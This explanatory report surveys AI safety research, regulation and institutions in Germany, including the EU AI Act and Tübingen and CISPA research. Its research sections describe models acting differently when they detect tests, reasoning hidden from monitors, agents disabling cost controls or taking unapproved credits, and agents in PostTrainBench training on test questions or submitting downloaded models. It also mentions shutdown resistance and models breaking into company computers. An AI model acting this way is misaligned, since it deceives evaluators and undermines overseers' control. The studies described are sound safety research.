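# AI safety research and advocacy in Germany

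## What does AI safety mean in Germany?

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Germany has strong research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, but few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier AI. The community of people who fear a catastrophe from such models is small. In 2023 the federal government resisted binding EU rules for frontier models, and in August 2026 it opened a national institute to study them. People in Germany use the phrase "AI safety" for at least three kinds of work.

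AI safety is hard to define in Germany partly because German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. In English, *safety* concerns things that may fail by themselves, while *security* concerns attackers. The Center for AI Policy noted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that few languages make this distinction. English translations of *Sicherheit* vary. For example, the OECD uses "Security" in the name of Fraunhofer AISEC, an applied research institute, while the Institut für KI-Sicherheit at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is called *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* in English.

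Among English-speaking researchers, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish AI safety from AI security by intention in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. Safety concerns unintended harm, such as harm from a flaw in the system, while security concerns deliberate attack or misuse. The German government made a similar distinction when it opened AISI Deutschland, its AI Safety and Security Institute. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the country's cybersecurity agency, is responsible for protecting AI systems and their data against attack and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, BNetzA) is responsible for unintended errors. The dpa-AFX news report *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives two examples of such errors, a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour.

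The same report concedes that the line between safety and security is not always clear. During recent tests, models from the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real companies' computers without anyone planning it. The cause looks like a safety failure and the result is a security breach, so either agency could claim the case.

### Three groups and their aims

Researchers on trustworthy AI treat safety as a property of a particular product in a particular use. Their field, a German and EU research tradition, covers robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs change), privacy, fairness and explainability. A typical example, from Fraunhofer IESE's *SAFE AI*, is a robot that works beside people in a factory. Today a light barrier or a cage shuts the robot down completely as soon as somebody enters its zone, which rules out close cooperation. Smarter protective functions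 would let people and robots work together without adding danger. In such cases engineers know the machine and the possible injury in advance, so they can write a requirement and test against it.

Security researchers study how an adversary could attack an AI system, for example by sticking a pattern on a traffic sign so that a car misreads it, or by wording a request so that a chatbot breaks its rules. Good results on ordinary inputs are weak evidence of security, because the attacker picks the inputs. These researchers also study attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, and such attacks brought frontier models to the attention of many German officials and managers. In June 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom called for a national AI security institute because of this threat. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut auf Weltklasseniveau* (2026) cites the cyber capabilities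 of Anthropic's model Mythos as proof that AI progress directly affects national security, and criticizes the government for lacking an adequate picture of what such models can do.

People worried about catastrophic risk study models that have no fixed use. They ask whether a frontier model could help somebody build a biological weapon, or act on aims that its developers did not intend and cannot correct. Most of the events they fear have not happened, so they argue from trends in capability and from laboratory tests, which sceptics consider thin evidence. Alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals that its developers intend, is part of this work. In Germany the KIRA Center, a think tank for AI policy, has pressed the government on frontier AI. Its paper *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* (Privitera and Leicht, 2024) said that other countries were quickly setting up state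 bodies and recruiting technical talent while Germany showed "far too little of this determination". The English text calls those bodies "AI security authorities", although the British one still had "Safety" in its name at the time.

The three groups share many techniques. A method for finding inputs that make a model misbehave is useful to an engineer who wants reliability, a security researcher looking for a way in, and a team checking whether a chatbot will explain how to culture a pathogen. Institutions also work across these groups. The BSI works on traffic sign recognition as well as on deep neural networks in general. Together with the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, it holds a yearly workshop on auditing AI systems.

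Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), has ties to more than one of these groups. He sat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment by scientists led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), he called for a German AI safety institute and said he expects research on trustworthy AI to show how to make AI safe. "What we don't have yet is an airbag for AI", he said. The Bengio report covers risks that all three groups would recognise, from unreliable AI agents and cyberattacks to possible help with chemical weapons. It also includes a finding that doctors became worse at detecting tumours after working with AI assistance.

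Conflict begins when someone has to decide what to fund or what a new institute should examine. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) warned that a narrow definition of safety might leave out ethical concerns such as bias in automated decisions. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on extreme risks, also saw the narrowing as potentially dangerous. A focus on security can therefore leave less room for both people who study fairness and people who fear losing control of AI, two groups that otherwise agree on little.

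In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) interpret the government's founding decision as mainly about cybersecurity. But several proposals for the institute's permanent form would also have it cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and loss of control over AI.

In one older dispute, fairness researchers often object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Those who fear a catastrophe reply that checks on single products will miss a danger in the underlying model. Another older dispute concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outside researchers need that access to find flaws, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release.

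### How German research is organised

Germany's sixteen states run the universities, and the federal and state governments jointly fund large research organisations. The Max Planck Society runs institutes for basic research and gives their directors wide freedom to choose topics. The Helmholtz Association runs big national centres with long-term missions, including the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken and the German Aerospace Center. Fraunhofer institutes do applied research and earn much of their income from contracts. The DFKI is a non-profit company whose shareholders include public bodies and industrial firms.

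ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of machine learning researchers across Europe. Professors who become ELLIS Fellows keep their existing employers. ELLIS also has an institute in Tübingen that employs its own research group leaders.

The Tübingen AI Center, with 25 research groups and more than 300 scientists, is an example of how these bodies fit together in one town. Seong Joon Oh's group on "Scalable Trustworthy AI" belongs to the university, Jonas Geiping's on "Safety and Efficiency in Machine Learning" to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and Maksym Andriushchenko's on "AI Safety and Alignment" to the ELLIS Institute. The employer probably still has some influence on what a group studies. An institute that depends on contracts will lean towards questions that clients will pay for, such as whether a robot is safe to sell,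 while research on loss of control is more likely where group leaders choose their own subjects.

### Who holds which powers

The states are responsible for universities, schools, most policing and the regulation of broadcasting. The federal government is responsible for defence and foreign policy, runs agencies such as the BSI and funds a large part of research. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that four cities were competing to host the national AI institute in early September 2026. Munich pointed to its technology companies, Berlin to the ministries nearby, Darmstadt to its expertise in engineering and cybersecurity, and Saarbrücken to its computer science cluster. The BSI already has an office on the Saarbrücken campus, which had about 30 staff and two AI units in November 2025 (Kühn, 2025, *Internationale Kooperationen bei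 KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*).

Most rules for AI products come from the EU. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a regulation, so it binds companies in Germany directly. Germany negotiated and voted on it as one of 27 member states, and the dispute of 2023 took place during those negotiations. The German parliament mainly had to name the supervising authorities, which it did in the KI-MIG, a law in force since 29 July 2026.

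### What the AI Act covers

The Act applies to AI systems according to the risks they pose and to general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act implementation timeline*, 2025). A model is the trained core, and it becomes a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface.

For systems the European Commission distinguishes four tiers of risk:

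- The Act prohibits practices with unacceptable risk, such as certain forms of social scoring, or emotion recognition at work except for medical and safety reasons.
- High-risk systems, for example in hiring, credit scoring or border control, have to meet strict requirements.
- Where the risk is deception, providers and users have to be open about the AI: a chatbot must tell people that it is a machine, and deepfakes need a label.
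- All other systems carry no obligations under the Act. When the Commission prepared its proposal, the estimate for this group was 85 per cent of all AI systems.

The high-risk requirements resemble a programme for trustworthy AI research. They include risk assessment, good data, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, and start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them until then for stand-alone systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, according to the consultancy Software Improvement Group. The law also adds two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' page *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

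General-purpose models have a separate chapter. In the 2023 debate most people spoke of *foundation models*, large models that learn from broad data and that others can adapt to many uses, but the legal term is *general-purpose AI model*. Springlex's *Article 51* quotes the full definition, which requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however the provider brings the model to market. The Commission also uses a simpler test based on the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, according to the Commission release in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

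A stricter category covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Its examples are lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and unintended loss of control over autonomous models. This category brought the concerns of the catastrophic-risk community into European law. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in it if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model.

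Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before the model exists. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. What counts as high-impact therefore changes as the field advances, but the compute threshold changes only if the Commission amends it under Article 51.

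Providers of these most advanced models must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice*, which the Commission calls a "voluntary, practical tool". The code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, confirmed it as adequate on 1 August, according to the law firm Arendt. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers had signed it by August 2026.

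### Who enforces what

Under Article 88 of the EU AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against a risk, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover and ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers. AISI Deutschland has no regulatory powers, so German officials concerned about a frontier model can study it and report their concerns to the Commission.

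National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the rules on AI systems. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises sensitive areas such as worker management, education and critical infrastructure, receives complaints and coordinates the other authorities (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Existing supervisors keep their sectors, with the financial regulator BaFin covering finance and the states' media authorities covering media. The states may also hand their own supervisory powers to the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports researchers' concern that spreading enforcement across so many bodies could make it uneven across the EU.

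The Digital Omnibus moved part of this work to Brussels, one of its main effects according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If a firm in Stuttgart builds a tool for sorting job applications on another company's model, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises that firm. If the model's developer sells such a tool itself, the AI Office supervises the developer, but the Bundesnetzagentur still supervises the German employer who uses the tool. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists exceptions, including critical infrastructure and the courts. A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can file a reasoned request, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

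### The main actors

| Name | Place | Founded | Kind of body | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen AI Center | Tübingen | 2018 | Joint centre of the university and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | Machine learning research |
| Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | Tübingen and Stuttgart | 2011 | Max Planck institute | Basic research on learning systems and robotics |
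| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Tübingen | 2023 | Research institute of the ELLIS network | Machine learning research, including alignment |
| CISPA | Saarbrücken | 2011 | Helmholtz centre since 2019 | Research on information security and trustworthy AI |
| DFKI | Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken and other sites | 1988 | Non-profit company with public and private shareholders | Applied AI research |
| Fraunhofer Society | Munich (headquarters) | 1949 | Applied research organisation | Contract research, including testing of AI |
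| Aleph Alpha | Heidelberg | 2019 | Company | Language models for firms and public bodies |
| Black Forest Labs | Freiburg | 2024 | Company | Image generation models |
| LAION | Hamburg | 2021 | Non-profit association | Open datasets and models |
| KIRA Center | Berlin | By 2023 | Think tank | Policy work on advanced AI |
| AlgorithmWatch | Berlin | 2016 | Civil society organisation | Research and campaigns on automated decisions |
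| Bitkom | Berlin | 1999 | Industry association | Lobbying for digital companies |
| BSI | Bonn | 1991 | Federal agency | Cybersecurity |
| Bundesnetzagentur | Bonn | 1998 | Federal agency | Central German authority for the AI Act |
| AISI Deutschland | Berlin | 2026 | Federal institute, run at first by the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur | Assessment of advanced AI models |

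## What do Tübingen's safety researchers work on?

Three research groups in Tübingen, a university town south of Stuttgart, study the safety of language models and AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser). They belong to a large machine learning cluster where most groups work on other subjects.

The cluster began with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In 2016 the state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society, the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, and companies including Bosch and Daimler founded Cyber Valley, an alliance to attract AI researchers to the region and connect them with industry. The Tübingen AI Center and the ELLIS Institute came later. The federal and state governments cover most of the basic costs by funding the AI Center and the Max Planck Society. The ELLIS Institute also has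 a large private donor, the Hector Foundation.

### The groups and their leaders

Jonas Geiping joined the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in October 2023, after periods at the University of Maryland and the University of Siegen. His group works on safety, efficiency, and how changes that make a model more efficient affect its safety. The safety questions on his institute page include how attackers can corrupt a model through its training data, how to put a hidden watermark into machine-generated text, and how much private information leaks when many devices train one model together. He also asks whether anyone can ever make these models "safe", and what the word would mean. His efficiency research asks how strong a model one can train with little computing power.

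Maksym Andriushchenko, who took his doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne, has led the AI Safety and Alignment group since September 2025. The group wants to reduce risks from general-purpose models, above all from agents that act without supervision. In *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, the slides of a talk from September 2025, he wrote that artificial general intelligence "is coming and we are underprepared". He also asked whether safety is possible at all for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can undo its safeguards. In his earlier research on attacks, he measured how well the safeguards of leading language models withstand deliberate misuse and found them brittle.

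The talk also gave universities a special role, which was to provide an independent picture and work on longer-term problems. Andriushchenko has close ties to the AI companies. He has helped test OpenAI and Anthropic models for faults, and he says on his Foresight Institute page that DeepMind, Meta and xAI have used tests he co-wrote. Such ties give a researcher knowledge that outsiders lack, but they also make him less independent. His AI Safety and Alignment Group publishes much of its raw material. By August 2026 it had put six datasets online, most of them logs of what agents did in its experiments. He also mentors in MATS, a programme that trains newcomers in AI safety research, and led a chapter of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

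Sahar Abdelnabi came to Tübingen in October 2025 from Microsoft Research in Cambridge. She did her doctorate at CISPA. Her group, COMPASS, works on agents that people can understand and steer. According to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*, the group emphasizes security, human aspects, and systems of cooperating agents.

In summer 2026 the three taught the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety*, a master's course on the safety of large language models and agents. It had a weekly lecture with exercises, ran from 13 April to 20 July, and carried six credit points, about a fifth of a normal semester's work. Students could therefore learn the subject as part of their degree, without joining a volunteer reading group or taking a fellowship abroad.

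### Can one AI check another?

Language models produce far more text than people can read, so developers increasingly use other models to grade the answers and label training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the two models are similar. The worry is that if both have the same blind spot, the checker will approve the mistake. Most of the team, including Geiping, worked in Tübingen.

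Resemblance is awkward to measure, because two good models agree on most questions merely by being right most of the time. Goel and colleagues started from a formula that Geirhos and colleagues had published in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share that would result if their mistakes were independent. It equals the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates. A k of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and a k of 1 means they always succeed and fail together.

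If two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 94 questions out of 100, then k = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67.

Two models that agree on 94 of the hundred questions share many more mistakes than unrelated models, which would agree on 82. Each model gets ten questions wrong. With 94 agreements, seven of those ten are the same for both models, while unrelated models would share only one. If the first model checks the second model's answers against its own, it could overlook seven of the ten mistakes, whereas an unrelated model would overlook one.

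This overstates the problem a little, because two models can fail on the same question with different wrong answers, and comparing the checker's answer with the other model's would then reveal a mismatch. The older formula counts such a case as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which counts it as disagreement. If the two models in the example gave the same wrong answer on only four of their seven shared failures, observed agreement would fall to 0.91. On questions with ten options, expected agreement would be about 0.81, and CAPA would be roughly 0.52 instead of 0.67.

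CAPA also accounts for each model's confidence. For every question, it multiplies the probabilities the two models give to each option and adds up the products. If one model gives an option 51 per cent and the other 49, they no longer count as opposites just because their top answers differ.

The team used this measure in three studies. In the first, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because a good judge resembles other good models, which deserve higher marks. When the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation dropped to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. For example, a large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers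 as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from a larger Llama model by Meta. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

In the next study, stronger models learned from examples labelled by weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the stronger models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from 75.1 per cent. They gained less when the two models made similar mistakes, although this correlation was modest (−0.35) once the team had allowed for the gap in accuracy. As in checking, differences help because a model with other strengths has something to teach.

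In the third study, the team sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The mistakes of the more accurate models overlapped more. This is the paper's most worrying result, because people will rely more on AI checkers as models improve and their mistakes become harder to spot. A company that checks its model with one from a rival developer gets less independence than it may expect.

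The evidence has limits, most of which Goel and colleagues list themselves. They used multiple-choice questions, while people mostly use models to write free text. They found correlations, and to prove a cause they would need a way to make a model less similar without making it worse. The models date from 2024 or so, so the exact figures may not hold for the systems of late 2026. It is still worth measuring how far a checker's mistakes overlap with those of the model under test before trusting its verdict, because this takes little effort. Developers would have to publish their results question by question, as Goel and colleagues ask.

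### Reasoning that leaves no text

Most current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a human or automated supervisor can also check a model by searching those steps for signs of trouble. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

An ordinary language model sends text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each word or part of a word. The new model has only eight layers, but it can repeat the middle four many times before it produces anything. With 32 rounds, it runs 132 layers, counting repeats. A user can choose more rounds for a hard question and fewer for an easy one. The team trained a version with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using the Frontier supercomputer in the United States.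 On some reasoning tests, it improved markedly with extra rounds, up to the amount of computation a model with 50 billion parameters would normally use.

Geiping and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency, and also count it as an advantage that the method can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. But this makes the model harder to supervise, because the extra rounds produce long lists of numbers where another model would have written sentences. The numbers are partly interpretable, as the team found that the values for arithmetic problems moved in circles over the rounds. Finding such patterns is still far from being able to tell that a model intends to cheat.

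How much supervisors would lose depends on how reliable written reasoning is, and many researchers in the field do not fully trust it. The design's demands on time and memory may also keep it from spreading. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a later study of such models, points out that every round adds to the waiting time and, with the usual way of storing interim results, to memory use. Geiping's model remains a proof of concept that illustrates his question about efficiency and safety.

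### Do models behave differently in a test?

A safety test is worth little if a model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied this problem in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, while both worked at Microsoft. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, such as requests for propaganda or a phishing email, with a plausible website or organisation in one version and an obviously invented one in the other. They gave the requests to three open-weight models that write out their reasoning, and had another model mark the passages of reasoning that mentioned a possible test.

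Abdelnabi and Salem then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity behind those passages. It could distinguish "this may be a test" from ordinary reasoning with 93 to 95 per cent accuracy. They also used it to identify which parameters to change to strengthen or weaken the signal. In one model, QwQ-32B, about 18 per cent of the answers to these requests originally showed signs of test awareness. They could reduce that share to below 1 per cent or raise it to 58 per cent.

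The effect on behaviour varied by model. Qwen3-32B carried out harmful tasks with realistic details twice as often once Abdelnabi and Salem had suppressed its test awareness, so a normal evaluation would have made it look safer than it was. In some other cases, compliance rose when they strengthened test awareness, presumably because a request without real consequences seems harmless. An evaluator therefore can't correct every result in the same direction. The evidence is also limited to three models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen family. Abdelnabi and Salem use "aware" loosely, for something that shows up in the text and the activations, and make no claim about human-like awareness.

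Test awareness is now the subject of Tübingen's largest joint safety project. On 10 February 2026 the ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced, in *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would support Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping for two years. The money pays for five full-time researchers and comes through the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute set up with government, industry and philanthropic partners.

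The researchers want to find out when models behave differently in evaluations than in normal use, and how to prevent it. They plan to publish tests, datasets and code for measuring and reducing test awareness, as well as recipes for "model organisms". These are models that researchers train to show a fault so that they can study it. The grant also covers models that deliberately do badly in a test and models that exploit the way their trainers reward them.

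Some of this work is already public, including a dataset on evaluation awareness from August 2026 with about 103,000 entries. The main difficulty will be that the researchers have to create the faults they study. A model deliberately trained to recognise tests may not do so in the same way as a commercial model that learned to do so by accident.

### Agents that take shortcuts

An old argument in AI safety, called instrumental convergence, is that a capable system will tend to resist being switched off and to gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Earlier experiments found models that resisted shutdown, but sceptics could reply that the instructions were ambiguous or that the models were playing a part in an obviously dramatic story.

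In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to rule out these explanations by making the situations mundane. The first two work at the universities of Bielefeld and Bochum. The three built seven computer tasks that an office assistant might get, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running although the budget is too small. It can cut back the service and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it has to save the results of a training run before a cost control ends the run, and the shortcut is to disable the control.

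Each task came in eight versions, which differed in factors such as whether somebody was watching, how clear the rules were, how much was at stake, and whether the official route worked. The team ran ten models through every version three times, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 in all. They scored each run by the state of the computer afterwards and ignored the model's written reasoning, because it may not reflect what led to the action. If they are right, hiding a model's reasoning loses less information than it seems to, and checking what agents do becomes more important.

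The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, and three of the seven tasks for 85 per cent. Blocking the official route had the clearest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the normal version. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

The results give the old argument some support, but less than the overall figure of 5.1 per cent may suggest. That figure pools all eight versions, including two in which the rules allowed the shortcut. Agents mostly broke rules when they could not finish the job otherwise, which looks more like excessive zeal than a drive to survive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim that the models were planning against anyone. But companies now run such agents in huge numbers, so even a small rate of ignored cost controls would add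 up to many incidents.

Andriushchenko's group found more rule-breaking in *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which mainly measured how far agents can do the work of AI researchers. It tested them on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which can only continue a text, into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small raw model, a test on which to improve its score, internet access, and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. Four raw models and seven tests, in subjects from school mathematics to medical advice, gave 28 combinations.

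| What took the tests | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw models | 7.5 |
| Raw models trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Raw models trained by Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Raw models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Raw models trained by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 |
| Raw models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| The developers' own finished versions | 51.1 |

The best agent scored less than half as high as the human teams, and only five points higher than adding a few examples to the prompt without any training. Yet the score had more than doubled in about six months, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6. On narrow tasks, some agents already did better than the developers. One agent trained Google's Gemma model to 89 per cent on a test of function calling (handing a request to another program in the right form), while Google's own version scored 67. The comparison favours the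 agent, which had to train the model for only one test, whereas Google wanted a model that could do many things.

The rules forbade training on the test questions and swapping in another model. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the runs, and it reported 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6 committed 12 of them, in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names slightly. Kimi K2.5, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, submitted a finished model from the internet after its own attempts had failed, and stated this in a code comment. A GPT-5.1 agent noted early on that it must not use an OpenAI access key to generate training data, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues suspect that by then the rule was no longer in the text the model could take into account.

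The data offer little support for another pattern they see, that more capable agents break more rules. The best agent was the worst offender, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, less than two points behind, and had no violations. Most of the weaker configurations ran only once, and the auditing model may have made mistakes of its own, a concern that the work of Goel and colleagues also raises. The evidence that agents broke rules, which nobody had prompted them to do, is stronger because many of the violations are visible in their code.

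Other researchers soon adopted the test. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, shows the test's results in *PostTrainBench*, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) used it to compare newer agents such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise agents' scores on it, and describes a way to mass-produce similar tasks so that models can learn the skill. Rank and colleagues had hoped that their benchmark would help people track the automation of AI research and study its risks, but people who want to speed up that automation now use it too. Any good measure of a dangerous ability will probably be used this way, and the group could have avoided it only by keeping the test private.

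*InferenceBench* (2026), another Tübingen benchmark, is even closer to ordinary engineering. Agents had two hours to make a language model answer as fast as possible. In 180 runs with 15 agent configurations, the best agent made the model about 8 times as fast as a simple baseline, while an automatic search through the available settings reached 11.5 times. Almost all the agents chose the same software and tried few alternatives. The safety findings were a by-product of the study, in which an audit flagged 11 of the runs for forbidden tricks. The agents' limited performance is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that AI will soon do AI research alone, but the result holds only for the models of spring 2026 and for one kind of task.

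### When agents have to share

Tübingen's work on cooperation is older than two of the three safety groups. It involves Bernhard Schölkopf, a co-director of the Tübingen AI Center whose own field is machine learning and causal inference. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin, Schölkopf and others let groups of language-model agents draw on a shared resource that, like a fish stock, grows back if they don't take too much. Most groups failed to preserve it.

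*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which reviews the later experiments, reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably lead to cooperation, and that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by cooperating. Schölkopf co-wrote one of the studies behind that statement. Safety tests usually examine one model at a time, so if companies let agents from different owners negotiate over prices, electricity or computing time, each agent could pass its own test and the group could still do damage. However, the agents' behavior seems to depend heavily on the rules of the setting, so a failure in a simulated commons is weak evidence about any particular market. Abdelnabi's group has made cooperation between agents one of its main subjects.

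### How much of the cluster works on safety?

Three of the Tübingen AI Center's 25 research groups have "safety" in their names. Two more, Seong Joon Oh's "Scalable Trustworthy AI" and Wieland Brendel's "Robust Machine Learning", belong to the related tradition of trustworthy AI. The others study subjects such as computer vision, the brain, the climate and learning theory.

A group's title can understate or overstate how much safety research it does. Matthias Bethge, a director of the centre, leads a group for computational neuroscience and machine learning, but he co-wrote both the paper on AI oversight and PostTrainBench. Geiping's group works partly on making models cheaper, and his model with hidden reasoning may make supervision harder. Of the papers described here, those on AI oversight, test awareness and shortcuts are plainly safety research. PostTrainBench is partly a safety study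 and partly a measurement of ability, while the hidden-reasoning model and InferenceBench are closer to general machine learning research.

Safety's share is smaller when measured by headcount. In July 2026, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* page listed four doctoral students in Andriushchenko's group, and the British grant pays for five researchers. The cluster has more than 300 scientists. Geiping's team is larger, but not all of it works on safety. Tübingen is therefore a strong centre for machine learning with a young and fairly small safety branch. In October 2026, two of its three safety groups were only about a year old.

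Much of the funding specifically for this branch comes from abroad. Bethge and a co-author of the oversight paper thanked for their support both the German research ministry and Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that has funded much work on catastrophic AI risk. The largest joint project depends on two years of British government funding, which will last until early 2028 if it began with the announcement.

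## What do CISPA and other research centres add?

Outside Tübingen, most German research that bears on AI safety comes from people who study computer security or look for faults in products. Few of them aim to prevent a loss of control over powerful models, but their results are still relevant to it, because developers don't fully control a model that follows a stranger's instructions or repeats private training data.

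### CISPA and its troubles in 2026

CISPA, the Helmholtz centre for information security in Saarbrücken, receives 90 per cent of its funding from the federal government and 10 per cent from the state of Saarland, according to *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland*, a parliamentary question by the Greens (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2026). CISPA will have at least 1,000 employees when its growth phase ends, according to its *Cutting-Edge Research for a Secure Digital Future* (2025). Klöckner (2026) announced in *CISPA Campus Brings Together Research and Innovation in St. Ingbert* that a new campus in nearby St. Ingbert is to hold more than 1,600 people, including those at start-ups.

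Machine learning makes up a large part of CISPA's output, although none of its six research areas has AI in its name. CISPA lists 53 papers by its researchers at the latest editions of the three big machine learning conferences, compared with 63 at the four big security conferences. Mario Fritz works on trustworthy machine learning, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic study what models reveal about their training data, and Lea Schönherr works on attacks on language models.

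In June 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that CISPA's close work with scientists from China might have let sensitive knowledge about AI and cybersecurity reach that country. In one research group, 18 of 19 members were of Chinese origin. CISPA replied that research security had always been its highest priority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Cispa weist Vorwürfe zu China-Kooperationen zurück* (2026). The federal government and the Saarland ordered a special audit, released the founding director, Michael Backes, from his duties and paused all projects with Chinese partners.

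KPMG's auditors could neither confirm nor rule out a leak, because CISPA's records were too poor. They found that somebody could have taken sensitive results out of the research network at any time, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer*. The research minister, Dorothee Bär, said that CISPA's doors had stood wide open. Backes left the centre in September. *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) reported in early October that the federal government and the Saarland are reorganising the centre and taking more power for themselves. The article also quotes Backes's reply that exchanging information within deliberate collaborations is the main purpose of science.

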